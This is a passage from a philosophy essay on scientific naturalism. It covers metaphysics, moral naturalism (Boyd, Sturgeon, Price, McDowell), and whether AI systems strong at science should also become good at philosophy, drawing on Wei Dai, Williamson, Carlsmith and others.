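The debate about electrons drew on physics throughout, but it did not always follow Ladyman and Ross's rule. Melnyk points out that the claim that there are no fundamental individuals would be worth knowing even if it did nothing to unify the sciences. The same is true of whether anything ever causes anything. No particular science is responsible for these questions, and Ladyman and Ross give metaphysicians the job of unifying the sciences for the same reason.

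The requirement to include fundamental physics causes further problems. It means that a claim that unified biology and psychology would not count as metaphysics, however general it was. Ladyman and Ross would assign such a claim to a broad special science, but Melnyk sees no good reason to treat it differently from one that unified biology and physics, since neither would cover everything. Humphreys adds that fundamental physics is often less secure than other sciences. For example, nobody knows anything about quantum gravity as confidently as doctors know that the antibiotic doxycycline treats Rocky Mountain spotted fever.

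Dorr shows that the rule also excludes good arguments. The argument from relativity against presentism relies on only one scientific hypothesis, so it doesn't show how two hypotheses explain more together. Yet it is a good example of how physics can bear on metaphysics. Under the rule, we would have to ignore it without being able to say which premise is false. Ladyman and Ross separately hold that hypotheses in other sciences must give way when they conflict with fundamental physics, and they could extend this principle to metaphysics. But then unification would no longer be the only test.

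The rule does not help any two scientific hypotheses to explain more, so if it is a metaphysical claim, we should not take it seriously by its own standard. Ladyman and Ross answer, in the symposium by Stanford and colleagues, that their approach is "just a stance". They recommend it, without claiming to have established it as true, because people who don't adopt it can invent possible worlds without limit. Calling it a stance avoids the contradiction but, like Michael Rea's suggestion that naturalism is a research programme, gives them no grounds for saying that metaphysicians with a different stance are mistaken.

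Ladyman and Ross have evidence that their advice is sensible. Melnyk observes that mathematicians and logicians agree on an enormous and growing number of results without doing experiments, whereas metaphysicians keep disagreeing. This contrast is a good reason to doubt that metaphysicians' methods are reliable, and perhaps to spend less time on questions that only those methods could answer, but it doesn't justify rejecting a particular argument whose premises we have good reason to believe.

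Kyle Stanford, another contributor to the symposium, thinks that naturalists can do without a special rule. If there is only one project of inquiry, as Quine held, then reasons for a belief are simply good or bad, whether they come from physics, history or philosophy. Ladyman and Ross instead think that scientists should establish the facts and metaphysicians should then unify them. Stanford's version is closer to the claim that philosophy and science are continuous, and it leaves room for metaphysicians to correct scientists. Melnyk gives an example of where they might. Neuroscientists often say that some activity is the "neural basis" of a mental ability, but they have no agreed account of what being a basis involves.

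### What armchair metaphysicians can offer

Katherine Hawley does the kind of metaphysics that Ladyman and Ross attack, and she defends it modestly in the exchange with Stanford and colleagues. She says metaphysicians' most lasting work is to separate questions that people confuse and to set out the possible answers. She doesn't claim that they have a method of discovery to rival science. For example, metaphysicians have distinguished several ways one thing can depend on another, and Ladyman and Ross needed such distinctions to explain how things depend on structure. Dorr similarly thinks the best thing about recent metaphysics is its clarity, more than its arguments.

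Ladyman and Ross agree that the distinctions would have helped readers understand their view, and might even have helped the two of them understand it. But they complain that metaphysicians draw distinctions without looking at science and then expect the world to fit. When it doesn't, some metaphysicians call the science incoherent.

Paul (2012), in *Metaphysics as modeling*, makes a bolder comparison by treating metaphysical theories as classes of models. She thinks this explains why metaphysicians need a range of competing theories and use thought experiments about fictional worlds. Brading (2016), in *Metaphysics as modelling*, argues that this defence fails. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that metaphysicians often have only simplicity and intuition to choose between their models. Observations can show that an astronomer's model of a planet's orbit is wrong, even though the model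 may leave out a great deal.

French and Kerry McKenzie offer a defence of metaphysics that depends less on whether metaphysicians are right. They treat it as a toolbox from which philosophers of physics can take what they need. Quine, for example, developed weak discernibility in the 1970s as a point of logic, and Saunders applied it to electrons almost thirty years later. Ladyman and Ross's rule is to judge a claim by what it can do for science now, which gives people little reason to develop tools that may become useful later.

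French (2018) considers several objections to the toolbox. One is that philosophers have to reshape the tools so much to fit the physics that little of the original metaphysics is left. Another is that if metaphysics is useful in this way, we have no reason to look down on metaphysics that ignores science. But a toolbox can be worth having even if most of its tools are never used, and the usefulness of a few is no evidence that the theories they came from are true. The tools also don't settle whether particles are individuals, because some support each side. Shamik Dasgupta, for instance, argues against individuals by comparing them to absolute velocity, which is undetectable under Newton's laws. French uses this argument to support the view that particles are not individuals, and weak discernibility to support the view that they are.

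John Norton renewed the attack on metaphysics in *Against Metaphysics* (2026), on simpler grounds than Ladyman and Ross's. He argues that we can learn contingent truths, those that could have been otherwise, only through experience, so metaphysicians who look for them before considering experience are bound to fail. Unlike the logical positivists, he does not call metaphysics meaningless. His argument is a strong objection to anyone who hopes to work out what electrons must be like from the concept of a thing. But it doesn't help us decide whether electrons are individuals, non-individuals or parts of a structure, because philosophers arrived at all three views by thinking about the results of experiments.

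## Where moral values fit in a world described by science

Philosophers can draw on many experiments when they ask whether electrons are individuals, but it is harder to see how an experiment could help them answer questions about moral values. Suppose Anna promised to drive her neighbour to hospital for a scan but went to the beach instead. Physicists could in principle trace the path of her car, psychologists could measure the neighbour's disappointment, and sociologists could report that most people disapprove. None of them would have reported that breaking the promise was wrong, although hardly anyone doubts that it was.

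Naturalists can look for a fact that scientists could study and that makes "breaking that promise was wrong" true. Or they can explain scientifically why people say such things, without assuming that "wrong" names anything. Liberal naturalists instead hold that wrongness is part of nature even though no science describes it.

The argument that thoughts must be physical applies only to things that have physical effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moral values arguably have none, so the argument doesn't settle whether they are physical too.

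### Goodness as something like health

The philosopher Huw Price uses "object naturalism" for the view that nothing exists beyond the world that scientists study, and that all genuine knowledge is scientific. Object naturalists have to find wrongness somewhere in that world or deny that it exists. In 1977, J. L. Mackie denied that wrongness exists and concluded that our moral claims are all false. Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon, who both taught at Cornell University, thought they could find wrongness in the world that scientists study.

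Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, compares goodness to health. Healthy people tend to sleep well, fight off infections and move without pain, and these features usually occur together because each helps to sustain the others. If someone has most of them but lacks a few, there may be no answer to whether that person is healthy. Health is still real, and doctors had to find out by research what it includes. Boyd calls a property of this kind a homeostatic property cluster. Biological species are another example. Some populations are halfway between two species, and a definition that assigned each of them to one or the other would hide the fact that species evolve.

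In Boyd's view, goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation, medical care, art and control over one's own life. In moderation, these goods support one another, and mutual respect, education and democracy help hold them together. Actions are good to the extent that they promote these goods or whatever holds them together. Boyd treats obligation as derivable from goodness but doesn't give the derivation. In Anna's case it is easy to guess, because her neighbour missed a scan and people who can't rely on promises find it difficult to cooperate.

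Boyd thinks we learn about goodness by observation, as we learn about other things that concern human beings. Some of the evidence comes from large social changes. For example, he thinks people could fully see what was wrong with slavery only after they had learned something about self-government from the first limited democracies. In his view, moral intuitions are like the hunches of an experienced physicist, useful only if the beliefs behind them are roughly right. A critic might object that most people have believed morality depends on God's will, which would be a serious error if Boyd is right. Boyd replies that biologists before Darwin made a similar mistake about the design of animals and still learned a lot of anatomy.

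Boyd admits that his defence depends on optimistic assumptions about human beings. The assumption that human goods support one another is open to doubt, since loyalty within a group may be strongest when its members have an enemy. If human goods often conflict in this way, they don't form a single cluster, and "good" may not pick out one property.

### Do moral facts explain anything?

In 1977 Gilbert Harman compared two observers. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of what she sees includes a proton. Someone else sees children setting fire to a cat and thinks what they are doing is wrong. Harman held that we can explain this judgment by the observer's upbringing and psychology, whether or not anything is really wrong.

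Sturgeon replied by asking what would have happened if the moral fact had been different. On this test, as MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describes it, a fact is irrelevant to an explanation if the same thing would have happened without it and we could have explained it just as well. Hitler's moral depravity is relevant, because he would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews if he had not been depraved. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), the wrongness of what the children did to the cat is relevant too. The act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel, so if it were not wrong, the children would have to be doing something else, such as petting the cat, and nobody would condemn them.

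Harman could say that Hitler's hatreds and false beliefs explain his orders well enough without the word "depraved". But a more detailed explanation doesn't always make a general one useless. For example, "He stayed at home because he was ill" is still a good explanation after a doctor has identified the virus.

A more serious difficulty is that Sturgeon assumes, for the sake of argument, that there are moral facts. The alchemists in Paul Churchland's story could have used the same test, since on their theory a metal that had not been "ensouled by mercury" would not have shone. Sturgeon therefore has a good answer to the charge that moral facts would explain nothing if they existed, but he needs some other reason to believe in them.

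### An open question

In 1903, G. E. Moore objected to moral naturalism by arguing that goodness is not a natural property. Someone who knows that an experience is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas nobody who understands the words can wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought the same would be true of any natural property we put in place of pleasantness.

Moore's test detects differences in meaning, but Boyd makes no claim about the meaning of "good". People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) reports that most specialists now think Moore's argument does not count against this kind of naturalism. Sturgeon wouldn't agree that he has to describe goodness in other words. If asked which natural property goodness is, he can answer "goodness", since a property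 can be natural without having a second name.

McPherson (2015) reports in *Open question argument* that the most influential modern defences of Moore rely on the role that moral concepts play when we decide what to do. If Anna concludes that going to the beach would be wrong, she seems to have a reason not to go, and it is not obvious how a fact about human needs could give her one. Derek Parfit and David Enoch thought that facts about what matters are a different kind of fact from those that scientists discover.

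Boyd concedes part of this, accepting that a non-human intelligence could know all about goodness and not care. He thinks human beings usually do care because of sympathy. We find out how other people are doing partly by imagining ourselves in their place, and doing so also makes us want to help. People who don't care are therefore usually bad at judging what is good, although some con artists may judge it well without sympathy. This plausibly explains why most people are moved by moral facts, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks Anna had a reason to keep her promise whether or not she cared about her neighbour.

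Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a different problem in the early 1990s. On Boyd's theory, "good" refers to whatever property has shaped our use of the word in a way that tends to make what we say about it truer over time. They imagine a planet much like ours where rules influence how people use "wrong" far more than consequences do. People there say it is wrong to break a promise even to save a life, and we say it isn't. If "wrong" refers to a different property on each planet, both statements can be true and we don't disagree, yet we plainly seem to. Boyd could reply that we wouldn't translate their word as "wrong" unless they used it to discuss human goods and harms. But even if they do, the exchange looks like a disagreement because they tell people to do one thing and we tell them to do another.

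### Why creatures like us moralize

That suggests starting with what people do when they call something wrong, which was Price's proposal in "Naturalism Without Representationalism" (2004). Shapiro (2020), in *Price's Subject Naturalism and Liberal Naturalism*, quotes his principle that philosophy "needs to begin with what science tells us about ourselves". Price calls this subject naturalism, because it starts with the speaker rather than with the thing spoken about. He argues that it has to come before object naturalism, roughly as follows:

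1. Scientists who study morality can observe people using the word "wrong".
2. To get from this word to a puzzle about what wrongness is, we have to assume that the word stands for something.
3. If speakers are natural creatures and words stand for things through some natural relation, then wrongness must be a natural thing.
4. But whether words work like this is a question about human beings, and so a question for science.
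5. So object naturalists need support from the scientific study of language.

Price doubts that scientists will discover a relation between words and the world that makes statements true. To say that "breaking that promise was wrong" is true is, he thinks, only to say that breaking that promise was wrong. The word "true" is useful for agreeing with things we can't repeat, as in "everything she told me was true", and we can explain that use without supposing that there is such a relation. The same goes for "refers". Stich had noticed that whether beliefs exist depends partly on how words refer, and Price in effect extends the point to everything that naturalists have tried to fit into the world of physics.

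A subject naturalist would instead ask what moral talk does for us. One answer is that people who depend on each other need ways to discourage behaviour that makes cooperation difficult. Anna's neighbour says "that was wrong" because she disapproves, and by saying it she presses Anna and everyone else listening to disapprove too. We can give this explanation without mentioning a property of wrongness, but Price doesn't conclude that the neighbour is mistaken. He can agree that Anna acted wrongly and say that the neighbour's claim is true.

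But historians can explain why people talked about witches without agreeing that there were any. Similarly, Mackie could accept all of Price's explanation and still say that moral claims are false. Price's answer is that moral talk has a different purpose from physics, so it doesn't fail by leaving out what a physicist would want. Talk of witches, by contrast, was supposed to explain why cattle fell ill, and better explanations replaced it. This is a good answer to the neighbour's complaint, but it works less well for Sturgeon's examples, where people use a moral word to explain what someone did.

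Object naturalists can also argue for their view without relying on claims about language, as in the argument from causes that thoughts must be physical. The reviewer of Price's 2013 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the assumption that words stand for things leads to object naturalism only if one already accepts object naturalism. According to Shapiro, Price has since acknowledged that someone could be an object naturalist without making that assumption. So Price has removed one common reason for asking where values fit into the physical world, but he has not shown that the question is confused.

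### Fuel gauges and reasons

If "breaking that promise was wrong" is true in the same sense as "the car weighs a tonne", it is hard to say what is special about science. Simon Blackburn thinks that scientific claims describe the world, while moral claims express attitudes, although we can earn the right to call them true. Price (2023) replies that once "true" and "fact" mean so little that they apply to moral claims, they cannot distinguish descriptions from other claims. Price also expects that any method of explaining why moral claims look like descriptions would work for scientific claims too. Capps (2014), in *Radical Pragmatism*, calls this view radical because Price no longer treats statements on any subject as mainly serving to represent the world.

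Price still needs some difference between physics and morals, and in *Pluralism, 'world' and the primacy of science* (2013) he finds it by distinguishing two kinds of representation. A fuel gauge's needle represents the level of petrol because the two vary together. Price calls this e-representation, for "external". A claim represents in the second way, which he calls i-representation, for "internal", when people can assert it, deny it, give reasons for it and draw conclusions from it. All claims do this, including moral ones. Scientific claims often e-represent as well, but Price thinks moral claims do not.

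The distinction helps with an old objection to the idea that moral claims express attitudes. Peter Geach pointed out that someone who says "if breaking that promise was wrong, Anna should apologise" hasn't expressed disapproval of anything. Yet together with "breaking that promise was wrong", the sentence implies that Anna should apologise. On Price's account, we should expect this, because being usable in reasoning makes something a claim.

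It also turns part of Price's dispute with Boyd into an empirical question. Boyd holds that facts about human well-being have shaped what people call good. If so, "good" tracks well-being somewhat as a fuel gauge tracks fuel, though unreliably. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues examined ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as returning favours and helping relatives. The moral judgments recorded about such behaviour were almost always favourable. Boyd would predict this, but so would Price, if the point of moral talk is to get people to cooperate. To decide between the two views, we would need to know whether moral opinion corrects itself when people are wrong about what is good for them, and the history of slavery suggests that such corrections can take a very long time.

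### Second nature

Boyd and Price agree that scientists set the standards for explanation, but liberal naturalists reject this. Mario De Caro and David Macarthur, who have edited several books on liberal naturalism, want a conception of nature that includes things that are "nonscientific, but nonetheless nonsupernatural". Their main examples are reasons and values.

John McDowell's naturalism begins with Aristotle's idea that people acquire a second nature. We are born with a first nature, which biologists can describe, and we learn to respond to reasons by learning a language and growing up among other people. Where a toddler at the window sees a car drive off and a woman waiting at her gate, an adult sees that someone has been let down. The adult learned to see this through years of hearing "but you promised", without needing a supernatural faculty. McDowell thinks that this upbringing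 lets us see moral facts that were already there. Biologists and anthropologists can help to explain why we have the concept of a promise, but they can't tell us from outside whether we are applying it correctly.

McDowell uses the example of a wolf to illustrate the limits of biology. Philippa Foot had argued that a wolf that doesn't join in the hunt is defective, like an oak with shallow roots, and that people who lack the virtues are defective in the same way. McDowell imagines a wolf that has acquired reason and wonders why it should hunt when it can eat what the others kill. Telling the wolf that wolves need to hunt in packs doesn't answer its question, because it already knows that and is asking what to do. Only a reason that the wolf has learned to recognise could answer the question, if anything can.

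The obvious worry is that people with different upbringings learn to see different things as wrong. A slave owner's son may have learned to see nothing wrong with slavery. McDowell answers that we can criticise any part of our moral outlook by relying on the rest, like the sailors in Neurath's image who repair their boat at sea while standing on its other planks. Scientists also rely on some beliefs to test others, but they can often build an instrument whose readings don't depend on their prejudices, and no such instrument exists for detecting cruelty.

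Hilary Putnam, who in 1967 thought that physics had solved the problem of the future, also came to hold that physics leaves out some facts. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he used the word "cruel" to argue that we can't always separate describing from judging. A historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked rebellions both explains the rebellions and criticises the king. Putnam added that scientists also depend on values when they judge one theory simpler or more reasonable than another. He thought that if only what scientists describe is real, there is no fact about which theories are reasonable.

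### Is there room in the middle?

In 2007 Ram Neta objected that liberal naturalism is not a distinct position. If the wrongness of what Anna did consists in facts that scientists can describe, liberal naturalists agree with Boyd. If it doesn't, they agree with Moore, who thought that goodness was real but not natural.

De Caro and Alberto Voltolini replied in 2010 that naturalists need to exclude only things that would violate the laws of nature, as miracles would. Values don't violate those laws, so a naturalist can accept them without reducing them to anything else. But goodness as Moore understood it doesn't violate them either, so this test would make him a naturalist.

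A better difference between McDowell and Moore is that McDowell explains moral knowledge by upbringing, while Moore relied on intuition. Even this doesn't clearly separate naturalists from non-naturalists. Russ Shafer-Landau holds that natural facts fully make up moral facts, yet calls himself a non-naturalist because he thinks we know moral facts by intuition and reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some critics think he is really a naturalist, and describes attempts to define naturalism in ethics as "a bit of a muddle". Wilfrid Sellars had earlier made a similar complaint about the naturalism of his father's generation, under which "one could believe almost everything about the world and even some things about God" (quoted by Keil in the volume edited by Moran).

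Suppose two people break promises in circumstances that match in every natural respect, including their motives and the consequences. Nearly everyone agrees that either both acted wrongly or neither did. Boyd can explain this easily, since he thinks moral facts are natural facts. Price can borrow Blackburn's explanation that a practice meant to guide behaviour would be useless if people could judge identical cases differently. Someone who thinks wrongness is a further fact has to explain why it never varies independently of the natural facts. Some non-naturalists appeal to moral laws that link the two kinds of fact, and Gideon Rosen and Kit Fine deny that the link is absolutely necessary. Liberal naturalists who choose the second half of Neta's dilemma need an answer of this kind, and saying that values are part of nature doesn't provide one.

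Shapiro, in a chapter for the *Routledge Handbook of Liberal Naturalism* (2022), avoids the dilemma by being liberal about how investigators describe what people mean and think. He would let them use ordinary terms, while leaving open whether moral facts belong to nature. To explain moral talk, he argues, Price has to say what people use "wrong" to say, and Price himself gives no reason to think that the natural sciences can capture that. Shapiro considers his approach naturalistic because it credits people with no supernatural abilities.

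Shapiro acknowledges that his proposal works only if we can describe what people mean by moral words without making moral judgments ourselves, and McDowell thinks we cannot. On McDowell's view, an anthropologist who cared nothing about suffering might learn a list of acts that her hosts call cruel, but she would have no idea whether a new act belonged on it. She might do better than he expects, just as Boyd's con artists do. If she could predict her hosts' judgments about new cases as well as they can, McDowell would have to explain what she had failed to understand.

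### What is left for philosophers

If Anna instead missed the appointment because she stopped to help an injured cyclist, nearly everyone would excuse her. It is less clear what she should have done if the cyclist had only a sprained wrist. Philosophers would have different work to do here under each of the three views.

| View | What philosophers can contribute |
|---|---|
| Boyd's object naturalism | A general theory of how human goods fit together, open to correction by psychologists and historians |
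| Price's subject naturalism | An account of what talk of promises and wrongs is for |
| McDowell's liberal naturalism | Moral reasoning from the inside, and criticism of the idea that only scientists describe facts |

On Boyd's view, a philosopher would want to know how much harm a missed scan does and what happens to trust when people break promises for minor emergencies. Those are questions for scientists, and Boyd says that philosophy is an empirical inquiry continuous with the sciences and with history. But someone still has to decide whether the scan matters more than the wrist. Boyd can say that this question may have no right answer, just as there may be none about which species a population belongs to when it is halfway between two.

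On Price's view, a philosopher can explain why "but you promised" carries so much weight with us, and leaves it to Anna and her neighbour to decide whether it carried enough. Philosophers may join that conversation, but they would do so as people who keep and break promises, and they could not work out what to say from Price's scientific account of moral talk.

McDowell's view departs furthest from the claim that philosophy is continuous with science, because he takes the judgment about Anna to be knowledge that no scientific method produces. But anyone with a decent upbringing can have this knowledge, and a professor of ethics may have less of it than Anna's neighbour. McDowell thinks moral philosophers depend on ordinary moral judgment much as Maddy thinks philosophers depend on the methods of mathematicians.

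## What the thesis predicts about AI systems that are strong at science

If philosophers use the methods of science, anything that has mastered those methods should be able to do philosophy. This is hard to test on people, because those who are good at both subjects have usually studied both. AI developers, by contrast, can choose what to train a system on. They typically begin by training it to predict text. They then set it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs and programs, and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. Some of these systems now do original work in mathematics and science, so naturalists can argue as follows:

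1. Philosophers use the methods of science on more general questions.
2. Some AI systems have mastered the methods of science.
3. So these systems should become good at philosophy without a separate philosophical faculty.

The conclusion needs the further premise that a skill learned on questions with checkable answers carries over to questions without them. Naturalism doesn't guarantee this. Scientists and philosophers both prefer simple theories that fit the evidence, but that preference doesn't determine how much worse a fit to accept for a simpler theory. Physicists have learned to judge this partly because experiments exposed their bad guesses. An AI system could learn the same habits from physics problems and apply them to the question of whether time passes, but it would have no way to check whether they suited that question. Someone can therefore accept that philosophy and science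 share a method and still expect AI systems to be much better at science than at philosophy.

AI success at philosophy wouldn't prove naturalism either. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophy is mostly a priori, and treats this as a reason to expect quick progress, since AI systems would not have to wait for experiments. Their success would support naturalism only if it came from skill at science in particular.

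### What each naturalist should expect

Papineau thinks philosophers usually have the evidence they need and only have to untangle it. A system that knew the science and reasoned better than we do would then lack nothing important, so skill at science should carry over strongly to philosophy. Kornblith should expect slower progress. If we learn what knowledge is by studying animals, even a brilliant reasoner has to wait until someone has observed animals such as ravens.

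For Ladyman and Ross, skill in physics matters most. They might prefer a system that had learned physics without picking up our intuitions about solid objects, but language models learn from human writing, which is full of those intuitions.

Liberal naturalism gives no reason to expect that an AI system that is strong at science will also be good at moral judgement. If McDowell is right that we learn to see moral facts through our upbringing, a system could be excellent at physics and still fail to see that someone has let a neighbour down. Language models have read many arguments about broken promises, which may amount to a kind of upbringing, but anything they learned from it would not come from their skill at science.

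Timothy Williamson compares philosophy to mathematics instead. In an interview with Liu, Wen and Ren (2026) in *Foundations and Extensions of Logic*, he called philosophy a science but not a natural science, and said that experiments help philosophers no more than they help mathematicians. He does not call this naturalism, a word he reserves for attempts to reduce everything to natural science. He would not rule out AI overtaking us, because "we human beings are not very good at philosophy". He guesses that success will come from combining conversational systems with programs that construct and check proofs.

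Williamson (2025) also gives a reason to think that skill might carry over. *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice* argues that philosophers' mistakes are usually instances of more general ones. The logical empiricists held that a sentence is meaningful only if it is a tautology or we can verify it, and critics pointed out that this principle fails its own test. Williamson thinks a worse problem was that the theory of meaning behind it could not handle sentences like "Jo is at home". We can verify that sentence in many ways, and English does not single out one of them as the sentence's meaning. A system could discover this problem by testing the theory on everyday sentences, without any skill peculiar to philosophy. But this kind of test works only when a theory has consequences for everyday cases. A-theorists and B-theorists agree about when every train leaves, so checking such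 cases would not help a system choose between their theories.

### Wei Dai's doubt

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an April 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, derives the prediction from Williamson's view in two steps. If the methods of philosophy and science largely overlap, a system that can do one can largely do the other. If philosophers make progress through thousands of small contributions rather than rare flashes of genius, developers can set thousands of copies of a system to work on parts of a problem. Its author leaned towards Williamson's view six months earlier but now thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right.

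Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer who has written about metaphilosophy since 2010, argued in 2023 that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that people do not seem to make progress in the two in the same way. He would therefore find it suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both. As evidence that the abilities differ, he observed that cryptographers have to be intelligent and careful but are mostly not good philosophers. This is weak evidence, since most cryptographers have never studied philosophy.

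His other arguments are stronger. In his 2019 essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he points out that a proof ends a debate in mathematics, but a new counterargument can always reopen one in philosophy. He divides philosophical reasoning into thinking up arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how we do both. Developers might train a system to evaluate arguments, but they have few good examples of original ones to train it on, and they can't observe how a philosopher's standards shift over the years. They can't observe this in physicists either, but they can reward a system for correct answers in physics without knowing how physicists reach theirs.

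In 2024, Wei Dai compared AI doing philosophy to AI drawing hands, which image generators then often gave six fingers. He expected developers to fix the hands, because they could take more photographs, they understood the anatomy, and anyone could recognise a bad hand. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* argues that philosophy has none of these advantages. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) makes a related complaint that theories keep returning after philosophers have supposedly refuted them, such as functionalism about the mind, which it says enthusiasm for AI has revived. A theory's return isn't always a bad sign, since atomism came back too, but it means an AI system can't simply learn from published debates which arguments failed.

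Someone replying to the April post asks why, if philosophy is a kind of science, nobody has formalised it. Mathematics has set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction that uses every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. A naturalist can answer that a formalisation of science already covers philosophy, and that physicists made progress for centuries before anyone had one. But Solomonoff induction only predicts observations, so it can't be used to choose between philosophical theories that predict the same ones.

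Another critic on LessWrong thought the dispute about classification was beside the point, and illustrated this by replacing "philosophy" with "religion" in a list of Williamson's claims. Most of the list still sounded reasonable, including the claim that religion is a non-natural science that pursues its own kind of knowledge. The critic argued that we expect AI to master science and mathematics because the world corrects mistakes there. An AI system that decided two and two make five would run into trouble, but one that adopted a terrible moral view might never do so. The parody is unfair to Williamson, who has arguments for each claim, but the point about correction stands even if all his claims are true.

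### Being able and being willing

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, asks separately whether AI systems will be able to do the sort of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and whether they will actually do it. He expects the ability to come by default, because systems better than people at everything will be better at philosophy too. That is true by definition, so it doesn't support the claim that skill at science is enough for skill at philosophy.

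Carlsmith worries more about whether the systems will use the ability, especially in ethics. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to a question such as whether to use pigs in medical experiments, yet we may care a great deal how AI systems extend them. He thinks all rational beings might converge on similar science and mathematics, but ethics may depend partly on what human beings happen to be like, so teaching it to an AI system may be closer to bringing someone up in a culture.

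This resembles McDowell's account of upbringing, though Carlsmith leaves open whether there are moral facts for an upbringing to reveal. Even on Boyd's more scientific view, an AI system could learn what is good for human beings without caring about it.

Carlsmith also thinks that philosophy is harder to check than other work that relies on judgment. A forecaster who wants to predict the next decade can practise on the next month, but moral philosophers can only see where opinion settles, and it may settle on a mistake. Asking people does not always help. Suppose an AI system has to judge whether a way of persuading someone is manipulative, and can predict that the person's answer will depend on how it words the question. It has to decide what manipulation is before it can ask. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai added that people disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong,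 so developers would still have to decide whose philosophy a system should learn.

### Trusting what has worked elsewhere

Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, has proposed a way to make up for the missing feedback. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train several extremely capable systems to reason by different rules. The rules would differ in how they weigh intuitions against simplicity, and judgments about particular cases against general principles. The developers would test the systems on mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to those that did best.

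The plan assumes that philosophy is continuous with science. If philosophers had a separate faculty for insight into values, a system's forecasting record would be no evidence about its ethics. The plan also automates the process that naturalists describe in their reply to BonJour, in which scientists learn which standards to trust from how well those standards have worked.

Suppose one AI system gives up an intuition whenever a simpler theory conflicts with it, while another holds on to strong intuitions. The first would probably do better in physics, where relativity overturned the intuition that there is a single worldwide present. In ethics, the same system might give up the intuition that someone should keep a promise even when breaking it would produce slightly more happiness, and accept the simple theory that only total happiness matters. Philosophers disagree about whether that would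 be an improvement.

Suppose a third system gives up intuitions in physics as readily as the first does, but keeps them in ethics. It would score the same as the first on every checkable question, so the developers couldn't use the test to decide which of the two to trust. They would need some other reason to think that the same rules suit both subjects. Naturalism may provide one, but then the plan depends on naturalism and can't be evidence for it.

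Bentham's Bulldog admits that the right way to reason may differ between checkable and uncheckable questions, but thinks the plan gets about as close to reliable answers as anything could. A reader commenting on the website of Forethought, the research group that published the post, replied that we don't have to rely on track records alone and can also ask whether a system's rules seem plausible in themselves. That is sensible advice, but judging rules by their plausibility is an armchair method.

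Another reader objected to the claim that philosophy is a priori. Nobody can check that stars still exist once they have receded beyond the observable universe, but we believe it because it follows from physics we have tested in other ways. Quine would have approved, since the example shows how evidence can support a claim that no observation could test directly. But evidence can do this only when a well-tested theory implies an answer, and philosophers who accept all the same physics still disagree about whether events really come to be.

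A more hopeful argument comes from evolution. Correct views about time didn't help our ancestors have more children, yet natural selection gave us a general ability to reason that we now use on philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that training AI systems for general intelligence might have the same side effect. The analogy works only if humans have acquired a good deal of philosophical knowledge, which is uncertain given how much philosophers disagree. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system that started with the wrong beliefs would still be wrong.

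### Links between fields

David Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, gives a reason for optimism that depends less on skills carrying over from science. He points out that answers in one area of philosophy often depend on answers in another. A question in metaphysics may depend on semantics, epistemology or physics, and nobody can keep up with all those debates. AI systems can search them for relevant claims, state published theories in formal terms and look for counterexamples, on a scale no group of people could match.

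He thinks existing systems are inventive enough for this, since they have disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry and found a new algorithm for multiplying matrices. He is most hopeful about decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics, but he acknowledges that there is no well-documented case yet of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.

A computer can check much of this work, for instance by confirming that a set of claims is inconsistent. But philosophers would then know only that at least one of the claims was false. Astronomers were in the same position when their prediction for Uranus failed, until the discovery of Neptune showed them which assumption was wrong. A philosopher who learns that presentism conflicts with relativity and some principle about what is real has to decide which of them to give up, and may have no observation to make that would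 settle the question.

### Three predictions that could fail

Naturalists who expect skill at science to carry over to philosophy should predict that scores in the two will rise together across AI models. The prediction fails if the models best at science are no better at philosophy than the rest. If it holds, that would be only modest evidence, because larger models tend to improve at almost everything. The evidence would be stronger if philosophy scores followed science scores more closely than they followed writing ability or the amount of philosophy in the training data. Ladyman and Ross should also expect physics scores to be the best predictor of metaphysics scores.

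They should also predict that training on checkable tasks improves philosophical judgment. This prediction tests the missing premise most directly, because developers can train a model further in mathematics and science, but not philosophy, and compare its philosophical answers before and after. The answers are hard to grade because examiners may reward views they share, but examiners can detect some faults without knowing the right answer. They can hide an invalid step in an argument and see whether the model finds it, or change the order of two trolley cases and see whether its verdict changes, as professional philosophers' verdicts did. If the extra training made a model better at physics but no better on these philosophical tests, the skill did not carry over to philosophy.

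Finally, naturalists should predict that the gap between AI systems' ability in science and in philosophy will not widen. Wei Dai fears that it will, leaving us with systems that are better than people at most things but lag behind in philosophy. To find out, testers would have to fix their list of philosophical questions in advance. Wei Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. On that description, a question would stop counting as philosophy once AI systems learned to answer it reliably, so philosophy would seem to lag however well the systems did.

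Even with a fixed list, a widening gap would trouble some naturalists more than others. Kornblith could say that the systems still needed new data, but Papineau would have to explain why systems that reason so well about science could not untangle the data we already have.

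## How AI systems have performed at philosophy so far

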